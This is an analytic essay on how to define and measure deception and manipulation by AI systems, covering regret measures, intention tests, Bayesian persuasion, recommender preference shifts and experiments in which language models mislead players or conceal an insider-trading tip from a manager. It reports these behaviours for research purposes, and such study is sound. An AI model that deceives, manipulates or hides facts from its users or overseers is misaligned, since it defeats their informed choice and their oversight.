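Belief regret matched people's judgements better than task regret every time, which suggests that people care more about what the listener ends up believing than about how much worse the listener does at the task. The combined measure did best, but it was a regression fitted to the ratings, which gives it an advantage over either component alone. GPT-4 is an old model, so its low scores are weak evidence about current models.

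The theory does poorly on several of the earlier cases. When noise garbles an honest warning about a minefield, the second submarine would have done better without the message, so the honest sender counts as deceptive. Silence never produces regret if the listener carries on as before, so the theory excludes the employee who lets a colleague keep believing a false news story. In the war game, $T$ would have held off without a signal and still holds off after seeing $S$ defend, so the bluff causes no regret either. The theory does exclude SmartVault, where the coordinates leave the human no worse off.

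Other accuracy-based definitions restore a condition on the sender. *Maybe Lying Can't Exist* considers one in which a signal is deceptive if it lowers the log probability the receiver assigns to the true state and benefits the sender. Under this definition, the honest submarine would not be deceptive, because it gains nothing from the other's error. But the definition still compares the receiver's beliefs before and after the signal, so a signal that only maintains a false impression does not count as deceptive.

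### Lies that help

Alice is 90 per cent sure that an invisible dragon lives in her garage. Bob tells her that dragons can't stand the smell of motor oil, which he has made up. She remembers the puddle of oil under her car, decides that the dragon has probably gone, and starts using the garage again. Bob's lie has moved her belief about the dragon much closer to the truth.

A white lie has the opposite pattern. A woman gives a poor speech, a friend tells her it went well, and she goes home happy, with a false belief about how it went.

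| Definition | Bob's lie | The white lie |
|---|---|---|
| Skyrms | No, because it costs Alice nothing | No, because it costs her nothing |
| Sobel | About the dragon, only if another message would have worked better | Yes, but not damaging |
| Task regret | No | No, if her happiness counts as reward |
| Belief regret | No about the dragon, yes about the oil | Yes |
| The 2023 definition | Yes, about the oil | Only if she acts on it |

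Most people would say that Bob deceived Alice about motor oil, even if it helped her. A measure of accuracy can reflect this only if someone counts the oil among the questions that matter, much as the bird's case depended on which states the modeller listed. Abdulhai and colleagues deliberately allow for false statements that bring a listener closer to the truth. That seems reasonable for judging whether a conversation helped. But Alice may want Bob never to lie to her, even for her own good, and that wish affects the result only if the modeller includes it in her reward.

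White lies are a stronger objection to requiring harm. Fallis and Lewis would drop Skyrms's requirement that the receiver end up worse off, partly because people often deceive others to help them. They also argue that the sender's gain helps explain why the sender sends a misleading signal, while the receiver's loss does not. Sobel, too, separates deception from damage, and allows that a doctor who withholds the details of a terminal diagnosis may be deceiving the patient to protect them. The US Federal Trade Commission does include a material effect on the consumer in its definition, which Sobel thinks sensible for an agency that exists to protect consumers.

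### Thormann's case for inner states

In *Defining Strategic AI Deception Through Generalized Propositional Attitudes*, Thormann (2026) argues that definitions of this general kind can't reliably separate deception from error. Thormann calls a definition *behavioural* if it doesn't refer to belief-like or desire-like states in the deceiver, and discusses two examples. The philosopher Christian Tarsney counts a statement as deceptive if it tends to move people's beliefs away from what they would endorse with all the relevant information and enough time to think. Leonard Dung counts a system as minimally capable of deception if it causes false beliefs because those beliefs serve its goals, where attributing "goals" to the system need only be useful for explaining its behaviour.

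Thormann tests these definitions on Mary, whose phone shows Tuesday when it is Monday. She tells John that it is Tuesday, and he laughs at her. She hates it when he belittles her, so she shows him the phone and convinces him. Mary is mistaken, but she meets both conditions because her statement moves John away from the truth and his false belief serves her goal of not being mocked. Similarly, a language model trained on forum posts may represent it as true that there is a seahorse emoji, and link to one of the posts to persuade a doubtful user. If it has the goal of pleasing users, it also meets both conditions. Thormann acknowledges that neither philosopher offered a definition of *strategic* deception, and that Dung gives beliefs priority in systems that have them.

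The alternative is to define strategic deception with simplified versions of belief and desire, which Thormann calls *g-beliefs* and *g-desires*. Together, these states cause behaviour that tends to bring about what the system g-desires if what it g-believes is true. They must also be separable, so that changing either one can change the behaviour. A thermostat qualifies in a very limited way, because its temperature reading and its target vary independently. An animal's alarm call that always triggers flight doesn't qualify, because the information it carries can't be separated from the response.

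A system $E$ then strategically deceives an agent $A$ if its behaviour gives $A$ a false g-belief or prevents a true one, $E$ g-believes the opposite, and $E$ behaves this way because it g-desires that $A$ be wrong and g-believes that the behaviour will have this effect. Mary and the emoji model do not deceive on this definition, because neither g-believes the opposite of what it claims. The butterfly, the click-driven recommender and the program that learned to bluff from a table of rewards do not deceive either, because none of them represents what its target believes. A game-playing system would qualify if it had learned to track which moves make an opponent believe something false, and chose its moves accordingly.

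Thormann argues that this category identifies the more dangerous systems, because a system that tracks what people believe can tailor its deception to each of them. That is plausible for an AI trying to hide its goals from its overseers, but less convincing as a general measure of harm. A recommender that misleads millions of readers in the same crude way may do more damage than a subtle deceiver with a few victims. Tarsney replies to such proposals that a system able to persuade people to do harmful things is dangerous "regardless of what's going on inside its head". Thormann agrees, but maintains that strategic deception is a better sign of that ability, with fewer false alarms.

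Defenders of effect-based definitions can also answer the objection about error without looking inside the system. They can change the sender's payoff from a signal and see whether the signal changes. Taylor and Bergen (2025), in *When Do Large Language Models Exhibit Unsolicited Deception?*, did this with 18 language models. Each model chose one of two actions and sent the other player a message about its choice. The instructions did not ask the models to deceive. Taylor and Bergen varied whether the players' interests conflicted and whether the other player moved before or after the message. A lie could influence the move only if the message came first. Every model misrepresented its action in at least some conditions, and the models generally did so more often when it could benefit them, a pattern that random errors would not produce.

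Mary is harder to clear with this test, because she does show John the phone more readily when it helps her. But giving her the truth would clear her, because she would stop saying it was Tuesday if she saw a correct calendar. The emoji model might well withdraw its claim after seeing the full list of emoji. The recommender, by contrast, would keep showing a misleading headline after someone labelled it false, because the label has no effect on its reward. So its headlines are not honest mistakes, even though it has no model of what readers believe.

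This second test is in effect the condition on $S$'s belief from the 2023 definition, so it makes the same mistake about the zealot, who would keep recommending his remedy even if he knew it was useless. It also leaves the definitions in disagreement about flattery. Suppose an assistant has learned to praise every business plan because users reward praise, and it keeps praising a plan after being shown that it will fail. Thormann's definition treats this as at most a trained reflex unless the assistant represents the effect on the user's beliefs and acts in order to produce it. An effect-based definition treats it as deception if the user believes the praise, and a user who invests in the plan loses the same amount whether or not the assistant represented that effect.

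## Manipulation and beneficial persuasion

Flattery can also work on someone who doesn't believe it. Suppose a user knows that the assistant praises every business plan, but pays for another month because the praise is pleasant to read. He has no false beliefs and knows all the relevant facts, so the assistant isn't deceiving him, but many people would still say that it is manipulating him.

Manipulation needs its own definition because it doesn't depend on falsehood. It can use true statements, as in the travel assistant's list of plane crashes. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) describes how emotional framing can sway a judgement whatever the merits of the argument. Manipulation can also use habits of thought, as when a video service draws a viewer into a long series that he finishes only because he has already spent hours on it. Carroll and colleagues therefore treat deception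 as a special case of manipulation.

### Incentive, intent, covertness and harm

"Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems" describes manipulation by four components: whether a system has an incentive to influence people, whether it intends to, whether the people are unaware of the influence, and whether the influence harms them. No single component is enough to make influence manipulative.

A system has an *incentive* to influence people if doing so increases its reward in training. The formal version is the instrumental control incentive, which requires a path from the system's decision to its reward through something about the person, such as her opinions. But a mathematics tutor that is rewarded for exam results has the same kind of path through its pupils' beliefs. A system can also manipulate without any such path. For example, a language model may pick up guilt-tripping by learning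 to predict novels and forum posts.

For *intent*, Carroll and colleagues ask whether we can understand the system as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour affects some objective. They suggest several ways to make this precise, including Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's formula and a test of whether the system adapts when the effects of its actions change. The tutor again meets the condition, since it chooses each exercise for its effect on what the pupil believes. Leaving intent out also causes a problem, because a system that tries random actions during training may once take one that is covert, harmful and well rewarded, and it seems wrong to call that accident manipulation.

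*Covertness* is the degree to which a person is unaware of how a system is trying to change her. Carroll and colleagues suggest how poorly people understand the system as a proxy for covertness, but give no formula. By that proxy, search engines would rate as highly covert even when they serve people well, because few people understand them. Asking users whether they noticed any influence is unreliable, partly because being asked makes them more likely to say yes. The games in the earlier sections don't help measure covertness either. At a Nash equilibrium, the target responds correctly to the signaller's policy, so the policy can't be hidden from it.

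Carroll and colleagues argue that covertness is probably necessary for manipulation. They call influence persuasion if the person knows about it and agrees to it, and coercion if she knows but doesn't agree. Franklin, Tomei and Gorman (2023), in *Strengthening the EU AI Act*, object that guilt trips manipulate people who can see what is happening. A son may know that his mother is making him feel guilty, know how she does it, resent it, and still cancel his holiday. She hasn't coerced him, because coercion takes away a person's acceptable alternatives, and going is still an acceptable option for him.

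Under the formal definition of *harm*, an action harms a person if they would have been better off without it. The organ-donor default may manipulate people without making them worse off. The submarine's honest warning, which reaches another crew garbled, does great harm but manipulates nobody.

Franklin and colleagues quote a definition that combines the components, under which a system manipulates if it acts as though it were pursuing an incentive to change someone "intentionally and covertly". This definition excludes a tutor that works openly and the random action in training, but also the guilt trip.

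### Comedy, drama and addictive videos

Ward and colleagues use a recommender system as a running example in their 2024 paper on intention. Half of its users like comedy and half like drama, and the system receives each user's preference as input. It can show a user comedy, drama or something addictive. Users watch the genre they like, and all of them watch addictive content. The recommender's reward is 1 if the user watches and 0 otherwise.

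| Policy | Expected reward | Expected reward if users can't be tempted |
|---|---|---|
| Match each user's taste | 1 | 1 |
| Show everyone addictive content | 1 | 0 |
| Show everyone comedy | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Matching tastes and showing addictive content are both optimal. Showing everyone comedy would also earn 1 if drama fans were certain to watch anyway, so comparing either optimal policy with it shows that the recommender intends drama fans to watch. A comparison with showing everyone drama gives the same result for comedy fans. Comparing the two optimal policies with each other reveals no intention, because they tie, like the taxi driver's two routes. Since the recommender intends users to watch under both optimal policies, that intention can't distinguish help from manipulation.

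The two policies do differ in their means. Suppose the modeller adds a variable for craving between the addictive content and the viewing. If users were certain to feel the craving whatever they were shown, comedy for everyone would be just as good for the manipulative recommender as addictive content, so it intends the craving. The helpful recommender doesn't, because its users watch without any craving. But the formula only establishes that the manipulative recommender intends the craving. Someone still has to decide that craving is an objectionable means and that enjoying a comedy is not.

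Now suppose that users sometimes fall asleep with the app on, which earns the recommender the full reward. If this happens regardless of what the recommender shows, it doesn't intend the viewing on those nights. But if it learns that slow nature films send people to sleep, it can intend users to fall asleep, even without giving them any false beliefs. Whether this is manipulation seems to depend on whether they opened the app to fall asleep.

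The last column of the table suggests another test: a policy could count as manipulative if it stops working when the target is replaced with someone who lacks the relevant weakness. With the user who can't be tempted, matching tastes still earns 1, while addictive content earns nothing. Ward and colleagues introduce this user only to illustrate an intervention. The test resembles the information link in the 2022 definition of deception, except that it removes a weakness instead of ignorance.

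### Persuasion that helps

The tutor passes this test because a pupil without weaknesses would learn at least as much from well-chosen exercises. Carroll and colleagues use the tutor to argue against proposals that treat all intentional influence as manipulation, because a tutor that avoided changing its pupils' beliefs would be useless. A real tutor might fail in part if, besides setting exercises that pass the test, it also counted a pupil's consecutive days of practice so that he felt bad about missing one.

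Graphic warnings about smoking are a harder case. They may tell smokers nothing new, yet Carroll and colleagues say they don't unambiguously seem manipulative. A smoker who couldn't be frightened by pictures would ignore a photograph of a diseased lung, so the test counts the warning as manipulation. One could reply that smokers know the risk but give it too little weight, and that the photograph corrects this. On that view, we should ask whether the target makes the decision she would have made after calm reflection, however she got there. By that standard, the warning isn't manipulative for smokers who would have quit on reflection, but neither is a made-up story about a neighbour who died of lung cancer.

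The organ-donor default has a similar problem. Suppose 70 people in 100 would agree to donate if they thought about it. If people have to opt in, 20 register, all of them willing. If they have to opt out, 95 stay on the register, including 25 who are unwilling. The opt-out system goes against the considered wishes of 25 people and the opt-in system against those of 50, although registering an unwilling person may be worse than missing a willing one. Both defaults work through inertia, since 70 people would be registered under either if everyone acted on their wishes. A government could avoid using inertia by requiring everyone to answer the question.

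People can also ask to be influenced, for example by asking a recommender system to get them to learn more mathematics. They know the aim, though perhaps not every method, and their consent seems to make a large difference to whether the influence is manipulative, but it doesn't settle every case. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes a case in which Alice asks her assistant to refuse all her future requests for unhealthy food, and later tells it to forget that and order fast food. If the assistant shames her out of ordering it, it is either doing what she asked or manipulating her, depending on which request has authority.

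### The honest prosecutor

*Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) gives a precise economic model of persuasion that relies on neither secrecy nor weakness in the person being persuaded. In one example, a prosecutor wants a judge to convict defendants, each of whom is guilty with probability 0.3. The prosecutor doesn't know who is guilty, but he chooses what investigation to run. The judge sees how he designed it, and the law requires him to report the full result. The judge gets 1 for a correct verdict and 0 for a wrong one, so she convicts if the probability of guilt, given the result, is at least one half.

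Without an investigation, the judge acquits everyone. With a perfect investigation, she would convict only the 30 defendants in 100 who are guilty. The prosecutor gets the most convictions from an investigation that incriminates every guilty defendant and three in seven innocent ones.

| In 100 cases | Result points to guilt (convicted) | Result points to innocence (acquitted) |
|---|---|---|
| Guilty | 30 | 0 |
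| Innocent | 30 | 40 |

He gets 60 convictions, and half of the people convicted are innocent. The judge knows this and convicts anyway, because after an incriminating result the probability of guilt is exactly one half. The only constraint on the prosecutor is that her beliefs after the investigation must average out to her belief before it. If $q$ is the share of incriminating results, then

$$q \times 0.5 + (1-q) \times 0 = 0.3, \quad \text{so} \quad q = 0.6.$$

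The definitions disagree about whether he has deceived or manipulated her:

| Definition | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The 2022 deception incentive | Deceptive | A judge who knew the truth would acquit the 30 innocent people |
| The 2023 definition | Deceptive in those 30 cases | She acts as though they were guilty |
| Skyrms | Deceptive in those 30 cases | The result raises the probability of guilt from 0.3 to 0.5 |
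| The survey *AI Deception* | Not deceptive | She and the prosecutor hold the same belief |
| Sobel | Not deceptive | Once the result is in, he has no other message to send |
| Thormann | Not deceptive | He doesn't believe that the defendant is innocent |
| Average regret | Not deceptive | She does no worse, and her beliefs are more accurate |
| Incentive, intent and covertness combined | Not manipulative | Nothing is covert |
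| Replacing the target with one who has no weakness | Not manipulative | She already reasons perfectly |

Under the 2023 definition, the prosecutor intends exactly the wrongful convictions when his investigation is compared with a perfect one. A perfect investigation is worth 0.3 to him, but it would be worth 0.6, as much as the one he runs, if the 30 innocent people were certain to be convicted anyway. He also doesn't count as believing that the defendants are guilty, because he would have no reason to change the investigation if he knew whether they were.

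The regret measure gives the opposite result because it compares the judge with one who heard nothing. She is right in 70 of 100 cases with or without this investigation, but the investigation raises the average probability she assigns to the truth from 0.58 to 0.70. If we applied the measure only to the 30 innocent people she convicts, it would show that listening made her verdict wrong every time.

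It seems more accurate to say that the prosecutor neither deceives nor manipulates the judge. The judge knows how likely each defendant is to be guilty, as the visitor to the open-air concert knew the chance of rain. The innocent defendants have a serious complaint, but it is about the judge's standard of proof and the prosecutor's freedom to choose the investigation. If the judge convicted only when guilt was at least 90 per cent likely, the same formula would give a conviction rate of 0.3 / 0.9, or one in three, and a tenth of those convicted would be innocent. An assistant that chooses which products to test and honestly reports every result can have the same kind of power over a customer, and a rule against manipulation wouldn't limit that power.

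### Natural changes in preference

The judge is no worse off than she would be with no investigation, but much worse off than with a perfect one. Whether the prosecutor has harmed her therefore depends on which baseline is used, as it did with omissions. For recommender systems, one proposal is to compare the user's preferences with those she would have developed without the system.

*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) defines *natural preference shifts* as, ideally, the changes that would occur in a user who had access to all content and full control over how her preferences developed. Nobody has data on such a user, so the method uses a recommender that picks content at random as a substitute for having no recommender. It then scores the content a real system delivers by the preferences the user has at the time,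 by those she started with, and by those she would have had with random recommendations. Content that scores well only by her current preferences suggests that the system has changed her preferences in a way that serves its own objective.

They tested this on simulated users. One recommender learned only to maximise long-term engagement, and another also earned reward for scoring well on the other two measures.

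| Content scored by | Engagement only | All three measures |
|---|---|---|
| The user's preferences at the time | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| Her initial preferences | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| Her natural preferences | −1.09 | 4.57 |

Judged by its users' earlier preferences, the first recommender's content had slightly negative value. The second lost some engagement but did far better on the other measures, partly because it was trained on them. The simulation also gave the recommender an incentive to change its users' preferences, because users were easier to predict in certain regions of preference space. Real platforms may differ in this respect.

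The choice of baseline involves a value judgement. In *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, Carroll and colleagues ask how to judge cases where users would naturally have become more polarised, and what counts as the absence of a recommender. It could be a random feed, posts in chronological order, a competitor's system or no platform at all. The tutor does badly on this measure if interest in mathematics is one of the preferences, because a pupil who came to enjoy algebra would not have done so if shown random videos instead.

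### Removing the reason to manipulate

A designer can try to remove the system's incentive to change people instead of measuring how far they have changed. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) takes this approach to *delicate* state, meaning parts of the world that deliberate action can easily damage and for which the right reward is hard to specify. A person's political beliefs may be an example.

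Their method trains the system on the reward it would get if its action had all its usual effects except those that pass through the delicate state. In symbols, an action $a$ earns

$$U_{\pi,\,Z_{\bar a},\,a},$$

where $\pi$ is the policy the system expects to follow afterwards and $Z_{\bar a}$ is the value the delicate state would have had under some default action $\bar a$. They connect this with Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's account of intention: the trained system doesn't intend to affect the delicate state, although it may still do so as a side effect.

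In their example, an agent tries to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way earns a reward of 1. The short way would earn 10, but a person is standing on the path beside a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river and takes the short way. When the person's position is the delicate state, the trained agent values the short way as though the person were still blocking it. Pushing therefore gains it nothing, and it takes the long way. If the person has fallen in by accident, it takes the short way.

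In the comedy and drama example, the modeller could make craving the delicate state and comedy the default. Addictive content then earns no reward, because nobody watches it without the craving, while matching users' tastes still earns 1. The method thus distinguishes two policies that cannot be told apart by the intention to get users to watch. But if the modeller makes a pupil's knowledge delicate, the tutor earns the same reward whatever it teaches. Someone therefore has to decide which parts of a person a system may change before applying the formula.

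The designer also has to say how the delicate state would have developed by default. Farquhar and colleagues propose simulating a trusted policy, using a rule for how the state normally changes, or freezing the state at its present value. In a simulated recommender with users' preferences as the delicate state, all three slowed the change in preferences without a meaningful loss of accuracy. The preferences still drifted because the simulation assumed that people come to like whatever they see, so even random recommendations caused some drift.

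Removing the incentive therefore makes a system safe only if the delicate state is also *stable*, meaning that actions not aimed at it are unlikely to damage it. Farquhar and colleagues say stability is hard to prove. In their example of an unstable state, the content that most interests a user may also radicalise him. A recommender that aims only to interest him would then radicalise him without intending to, much as the AI in SmartVault leaves its overseer ignorant.

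### Whose preferences count?

The 2024 paper by Carroll and colleagues argues that the diagram and the payoffs may not be enough to tell good influence from bad. In its example, Bob doesn't want to see conspiracy videos, and at first he values each one at −100. Watching them turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who values each one at 100. An AI that maximises Bob's total moment-by-moment satisfaction converts him whenever it has more than two steps, because the later gains then outweigh the first loss. This looks like manipulation. An AI that uses his initial preferences leaves him alone, but if Bob starts out as a conspiracy theorist, it keeps showing him the videos indefinitely.

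Suppose instead that the videos are physiotherapy sessions, which Bob hates until he has been to one and then values highly. The numbers and the diagram are the same, but most people would be glad that the AI got him to go. Carroll and colleagues make the general point that the story can change while the mathematics stays the same. A definition that uses only the diagram, the probabilities and the payoffs gives both stories the same verdict, so it will be wrong about at least one of them.

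Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways of deciding whose preferences an AI should serve. Each either allows some influence that seems objectionable or is so cautious that the AI should do nothing in many settings. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, and his assistant could motivate him to become one, but he would then dislike the life. The assistant should encourage him if it goes by his present preferences, but leave him alone if it goes by his later ones. Neither choice seems clearly right. Carroll and colleagues note that people often help each other acceptably without a theory that settles such cases, and hope that AI assistants can too.

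### Measuring manipulation in conversations

Evaluations of language models differ greatly in how far they try to distinguish manipulation from beneficial persuasion. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) counts any significant shift in opinion as successful "persuasion and manipulation", and reports success rates from 82.2 to 98.8 per cent for six models. A good mathematics tutor would also score highly by this standard. *CogManip* (2026) instead gives rules for recognising 15 strategies. Under its rules, a model is "doubling down" only if it plans in its reasoning not to compromise and then refuses to admit the limits of its position to the user. This comes closer to testing intent. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026) concludes that current frameworks don't yet reliably tell beneficial support, legitimate persuasion and manipulation apart.

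In the largest of these studies, *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (March 2026), Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues define manipulation as influencing someone's decision by deliberately bypassing or weakening their capacity to reason. Rational persuasion, by contrast, openly offers facts and evidence for the person to weigh. In their view, manipulation always involves *process harm*, because it disregards the person's deliberation, but does not always lead to *outcome harm*. The European Union's AI Act covers less, since it prohibits manipulative techniques only when they cause or are likely to cause significant harm.

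The nine experiments involved 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Participants discussed a public policy, an investment or a food supplement with Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which had a hidden goal of moving them towards one option. In one condition, the researchers also told the model to use manipulative techniques. In another, they gave it only the goal and told it not to deceive or invent anything. A third group read one-sided information cards instead of talking to the model. The researchers then measured changes in belief and whether people would sign a petition, consult an adviser or give up some of their bonus payment.

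The study measured process harm only in the conversations about public policy, by having a language model look for eight manipulative cues, such as appeals to fear, appeals to guilt and false urgency. At least one cue appeared in 30.3 per cent of responses when the tested model was told to manipulate, and in 8.8 per cent when it was given only the goal. But the two conditions didn't differ significantly in how often people changed their beliefs or acted on them. The tested model often influenced people more than the cards did. It was most effective on investments and least effective on supplements. With only the goal, it strengthened people's existing beliefs about supplements less often than the cards did.

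People were less likely to move towards the model's position in conversations where it appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely where it disparaged other groups or cast doubt on people's surroundings. Akbulut and colleagues did not correct these correlations for the number of comparisons, and the cause could run either way. For example, the model may have appealed to fear mainly when people were already resisting. The outcome measures also include people whom the model convinced with good arguments, so the researchers call them measures of persuasive rather than manipulative success.

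Their definition of manipulation could be stated causally with tools from the earlier sections. Let $B$ be a variable such as guilt or craving, through which a message affects $T$'s decision without changing how $T$ assesses the reasons. Let $\hat\pi$ be a policy of presenting only the evidence. Then $S$, following policy $\pi$, manipulates $T$ if it intends the value of $B$ as a means to $T$'s decision, and

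$$D_T(\pi) \;\neq\; D_T\big(\pi \text{ with } B \text{ set to } B_{\hat\pi}\big),$$

which means that $T$ would have decided differently if $B$ had been as it is when $T$ sees only the evidence. The condition covers the guilt trip, which a requirement of covertness leaves out, and the addictive videos. It excludes the tutor's exercises and the honest prosecutor. (Akbulut and colleagues also count misrepresenting information as manipulation, which would need one of the definitions of deception as well.)

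The March experiments don't test this condition, because the instructions to the model changed whole conversations and not just the cues. A closer test would randomly assign people to messages that contain the same evidence, either with or without an appeal to guilt. A writer can usually remove an appeal to guilt without removing any information, but fear is harder to isolate. A warning that a supplement can damage the liver frightens and informs people with the same words, so removing the frightening part would also remove the evidence.

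## Applying the definitions to language models

An experimenter who wants to guarantee an outcome for a language model usually has to write the guarantee into the prompt, and the added sentence may change many other things too. Small games don't have this problem, so researchers could apply the 2023 definition to them exactly.

### What a verdict requires

Sahbane and colleagues turned the definition into a program that takes a proposition $\phi$, a policy for each player, and a reference policy to compare with $S$'s. The program goes through every setting of the game. The war game has two settings, because $S$ is either strong or weak. Their betting game has six, because there are three numbers and $S$ may or may not stand to gain from a wrong bet. In each setting, the program checks whether $S$ intends $T$'s decision, whether each player believes $\phi$, and whether $\phi$ is true. It reports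 deception if all the conditions hold in at least one setting.

When $S$ simply maximised its reward, it learned a deceptive policy in both games. The two remedies were shielding and training $S$ as though its action could not affect $T$. Only shielding produced a useful honest policy in the betting game, but both remedies did equally well in the war game. There, $S$ preferred to defend when strong and retreat when weak. Training it as though it could not affect $T$ left only this preference, so it learned the same honest policy as it did with shielding.

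The check was exact because Sahbane and colleagues had written the games. They knew the payoffs, could list the settings, and could change one variable without changing the others. For larger problems, they suggested checking a random sample of settings. But a language model's settings include every text a user might type, and nobody has a list of its payoffs.

The 2024 account of intention applies to the agent's own model of its situation, so judging a language model first requires a causal diagram that the system and the observer share. An observer may draw arrows from the hotel assistant's phrase to the customer's belief, and from that belief to a booking. But if the assistant takes the customer to be a character in an exercise, its own model contains no booking that it could intend to cause.

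The intervention must also change only the outcome in question. Telling the assistant that the customer has already paid guarantees the booking, but it also turns a sales conversation into a confirmation, and the phrase may disappear for that reason alone. (The sentence that GPT-4 received about C-4 had the same fault, since it named the explosive as well as guaranteeing the outcome.)

Finally, the experimenter has to separate the effect of the guarantee's meaning from the effect of its wording. In the game-theoretic sense, a trained model has one fixed policy, which gives a probability for each next word after any text. A new prompt shows another part of that policy. The behavioural test of intention instead treats the model's behaviour under each prompt as a separate policy, so a difference between them is evidence only if the guarantee's meaning caused it. Paraphrases help to check this,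 as do control sentences that have the same form but guarantee nothing.

### Transcripts that look deceptive

Yakov Shkolnikov, an independent researcher, shows in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* that a transcript can establish little without such checks. A machine could toss two coins to complete the statement "I will/will not trade on insider information. I will/will not admit this to the user." One time in four, it would say that it will trade and will not admit it. A method that uses only transcripts would count this as deceit, although the second coin toss does not depend on the first or on the user.

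The behavioural test of intention correctly implies that the machine does not intend to deceive, because guaranteeing what the user believes would not change how the coins fall. The result would be the same if the coins were biased so that the machine made the deceptive statement more often.

Shkolnikov describes four errors that researchers can make when they move from a transcript to a claim about the model:

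| Error | What the researcher observes | What it does not establish |
|---|---|---|
| Deferred commitment | The model reports an earlier choice, or a reason for it | The choice or reason existed before the question |
| Selection misattribution | The model gives a false answer | The model preferred that answer |
| Utility misattribution | The model prefers a false answer | It does so because misleading someone brings an advantage |
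| Emergence misattribution | The model misleads for an advantage in a new setting | The strategy or goal originated in the model |

Shkolnikov tested for these errors in experiments on two models with public weights, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B. Public weights let an experimenter read the probability of each possible answer before the model gives one.

In the first experiment, Shkolnikov gave the models ten numbered options and told them to choose one secretly and reply only "DONE". The text up to that point was identical in every run, so the model was in the same state each time and any choice would have been the same. When Shkolnikov later asked which option they had chosen, the answers were spread across all ten. When the prompt stated a secret choice, the models assigned that option a probability of about 99.9 per cent. The models could therefore report a secret choice they had been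 given, but the instruction to choose one had not made them do so.

Explanations followed the same pattern. Once an answer was in the conversation, the models gave reasons for it. An auditor who asks a coding agent why its report didn't mention a missing file may therefore get a reason the model made up afterwards. *The Point of No Return* (2026) describes a method that doesn't rely on the model's later explanations. It samples many continuations from successive points in a model's written reasoning and estimates how often the model goes on to deceive from each point. A sharp rise after a particular sentence suggests that the model became committed to deceiving at that point.

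In the second experiment, which concerned false answers, the models read a twenty-line equipment log and answered questions such as whether it recorded more than five warnings. Language models usually discard the least likely words, then pick each word at random from the rest according to its probability. Out of 480 cases each, this procedure left the false answer possible in 123 for Gemma and 31 for Qwen. In those cases, about one answer in five was false, and some of the false answers had a lower probability than the true one.

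Shkolnikov concludes that the model's ranking of the answers, rather than the answer it happens to give, indicates a potentially deceitful preference. This test is too strict for bluffing, because in many games the best policy is to bluff only occasionally. A poker program that bluffs on one weak hand in ten always ranks honesty first, but it still bluffs for gain. A better test seems to be whether the probability of the false answer rises when being believed would bring an advantage. Shkolnikov's later experiments measure such changes.

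A consistent preference for false answers can also have an innocent cause. In *Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies*, Wu, Du and colleagues (2025) gave 16 models lists of who could contact whom and asked whether one person could reach another through the others. They inferred a hidden intention if a model did better on complete chains than on equally long chains with a missing link, or the reverse. They inferred deceptive behaviour if the model got a long question wrong but answered a shorter, related one correctly. They acknowledge that neither score is enough alone, but treat high values on both as strong evidence of deception.

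But suppose a model checks short chains correctly and guesses on long ones, calling nine in ten of them complete. It then classifies 90 per cent of complete long chains correctly, but only 10 per cent of broken ones. The intention score is the logarithm of the ratio of these two figures, so it is $\ln 9 \approx 2.2$. A score of 0 would mean no bias. The model also often gets the long question wrong and the short one right. Both scores are therefore high, although the model is only guessing badly. Shkolnikov makes the related objection that the task gives the model no advantage from misleading anyone.

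### Does the model conceal because it can mislead?

The third experiment gave the models a possible reason to mislead. In a scenario adapted from work by Jérémy Scheurer and colleagues, a trading system called Alpha receives a confidential tip about a merger and buys shares. Its manager, Amy, asks whether it had non-public information before the announcement. In one version of the prompt, Amy knew only what Alpha reported about the trade's origin, and in the other she had already seen the tip. Both versions specified that the report would not affect the gains.

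Shkolnikov measured how much of the probability on the two possible answers went to the concealing one. It was higher when Amy did not already know, but the size of the difference depended heavily on how she put the question:

| Increase in concealment when Amy doesn't know | Gemma | Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| Positive wording ("No" conceals the tip) | 59 points | 25 points |
| Negative wording ("Yes" conceals the tip) | 8 points | 1 point |
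| Average | 33 points | 13 points |

A simple model suggests why. Suppose Amy's ignorance adds $c$ points to concealment and also adds $n$ points to the answer "No", whatever "No" means. For Gemma,

$$c + n = 59 \quad\text{and}\quad c - n = 8, \quad\text{so}\quad c = 33.5 \ \text{ and } \ n = 25.5.$$

The same calculation for Qwen gives $c = 13$ and $n = 12$. On this reading, nearly half of the effect under positive wording is a shift towards saying "No" rather than hiding the tip. The calculation assumes that the two effects add up, which would be wrong if, for example, a model hardly ever concealed under one of the wordings. An experimenter using only positive questions would still have greatly overstated the effect, and one using only negative questions might have found almost nothing in Qwen.

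The averages are still evidence that the models respond to whether a report can mislead its reader. The coin machine would not, and neither would a model that concealed tips purely out of habit. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* applies a similar test to a dog that whines at the door when it only wants to play outside. If the dog keeps whining at an owner who is clearly sceptical, it has probably just learned that whining opens doors.

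Telling Alpha that Amy has seen the tip corresponds to the information link in the 2022 definition, which gives the target the truth. The counterfactual test of intention would instead guarantee the *false* belief, for instance by telling Alpha that Amy is convinced the trade came from public research and will not change her mind. The difference matters because an informed Amy would catch a lie, so a model might be more honest with her even if it didn't care what she believed.

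One way to separate these reasons is to say that Amy will never read the report, because she could then neither be misled by a lie nor expose it. Shkolnikov included this condition in a follow-up, along with control sentences about the quarterly figures. The first run failed its checks on whether the models understood the conditions. A revised version still didn't establish that a change in Amy's beliefs linked her knowledge to the models' answers.

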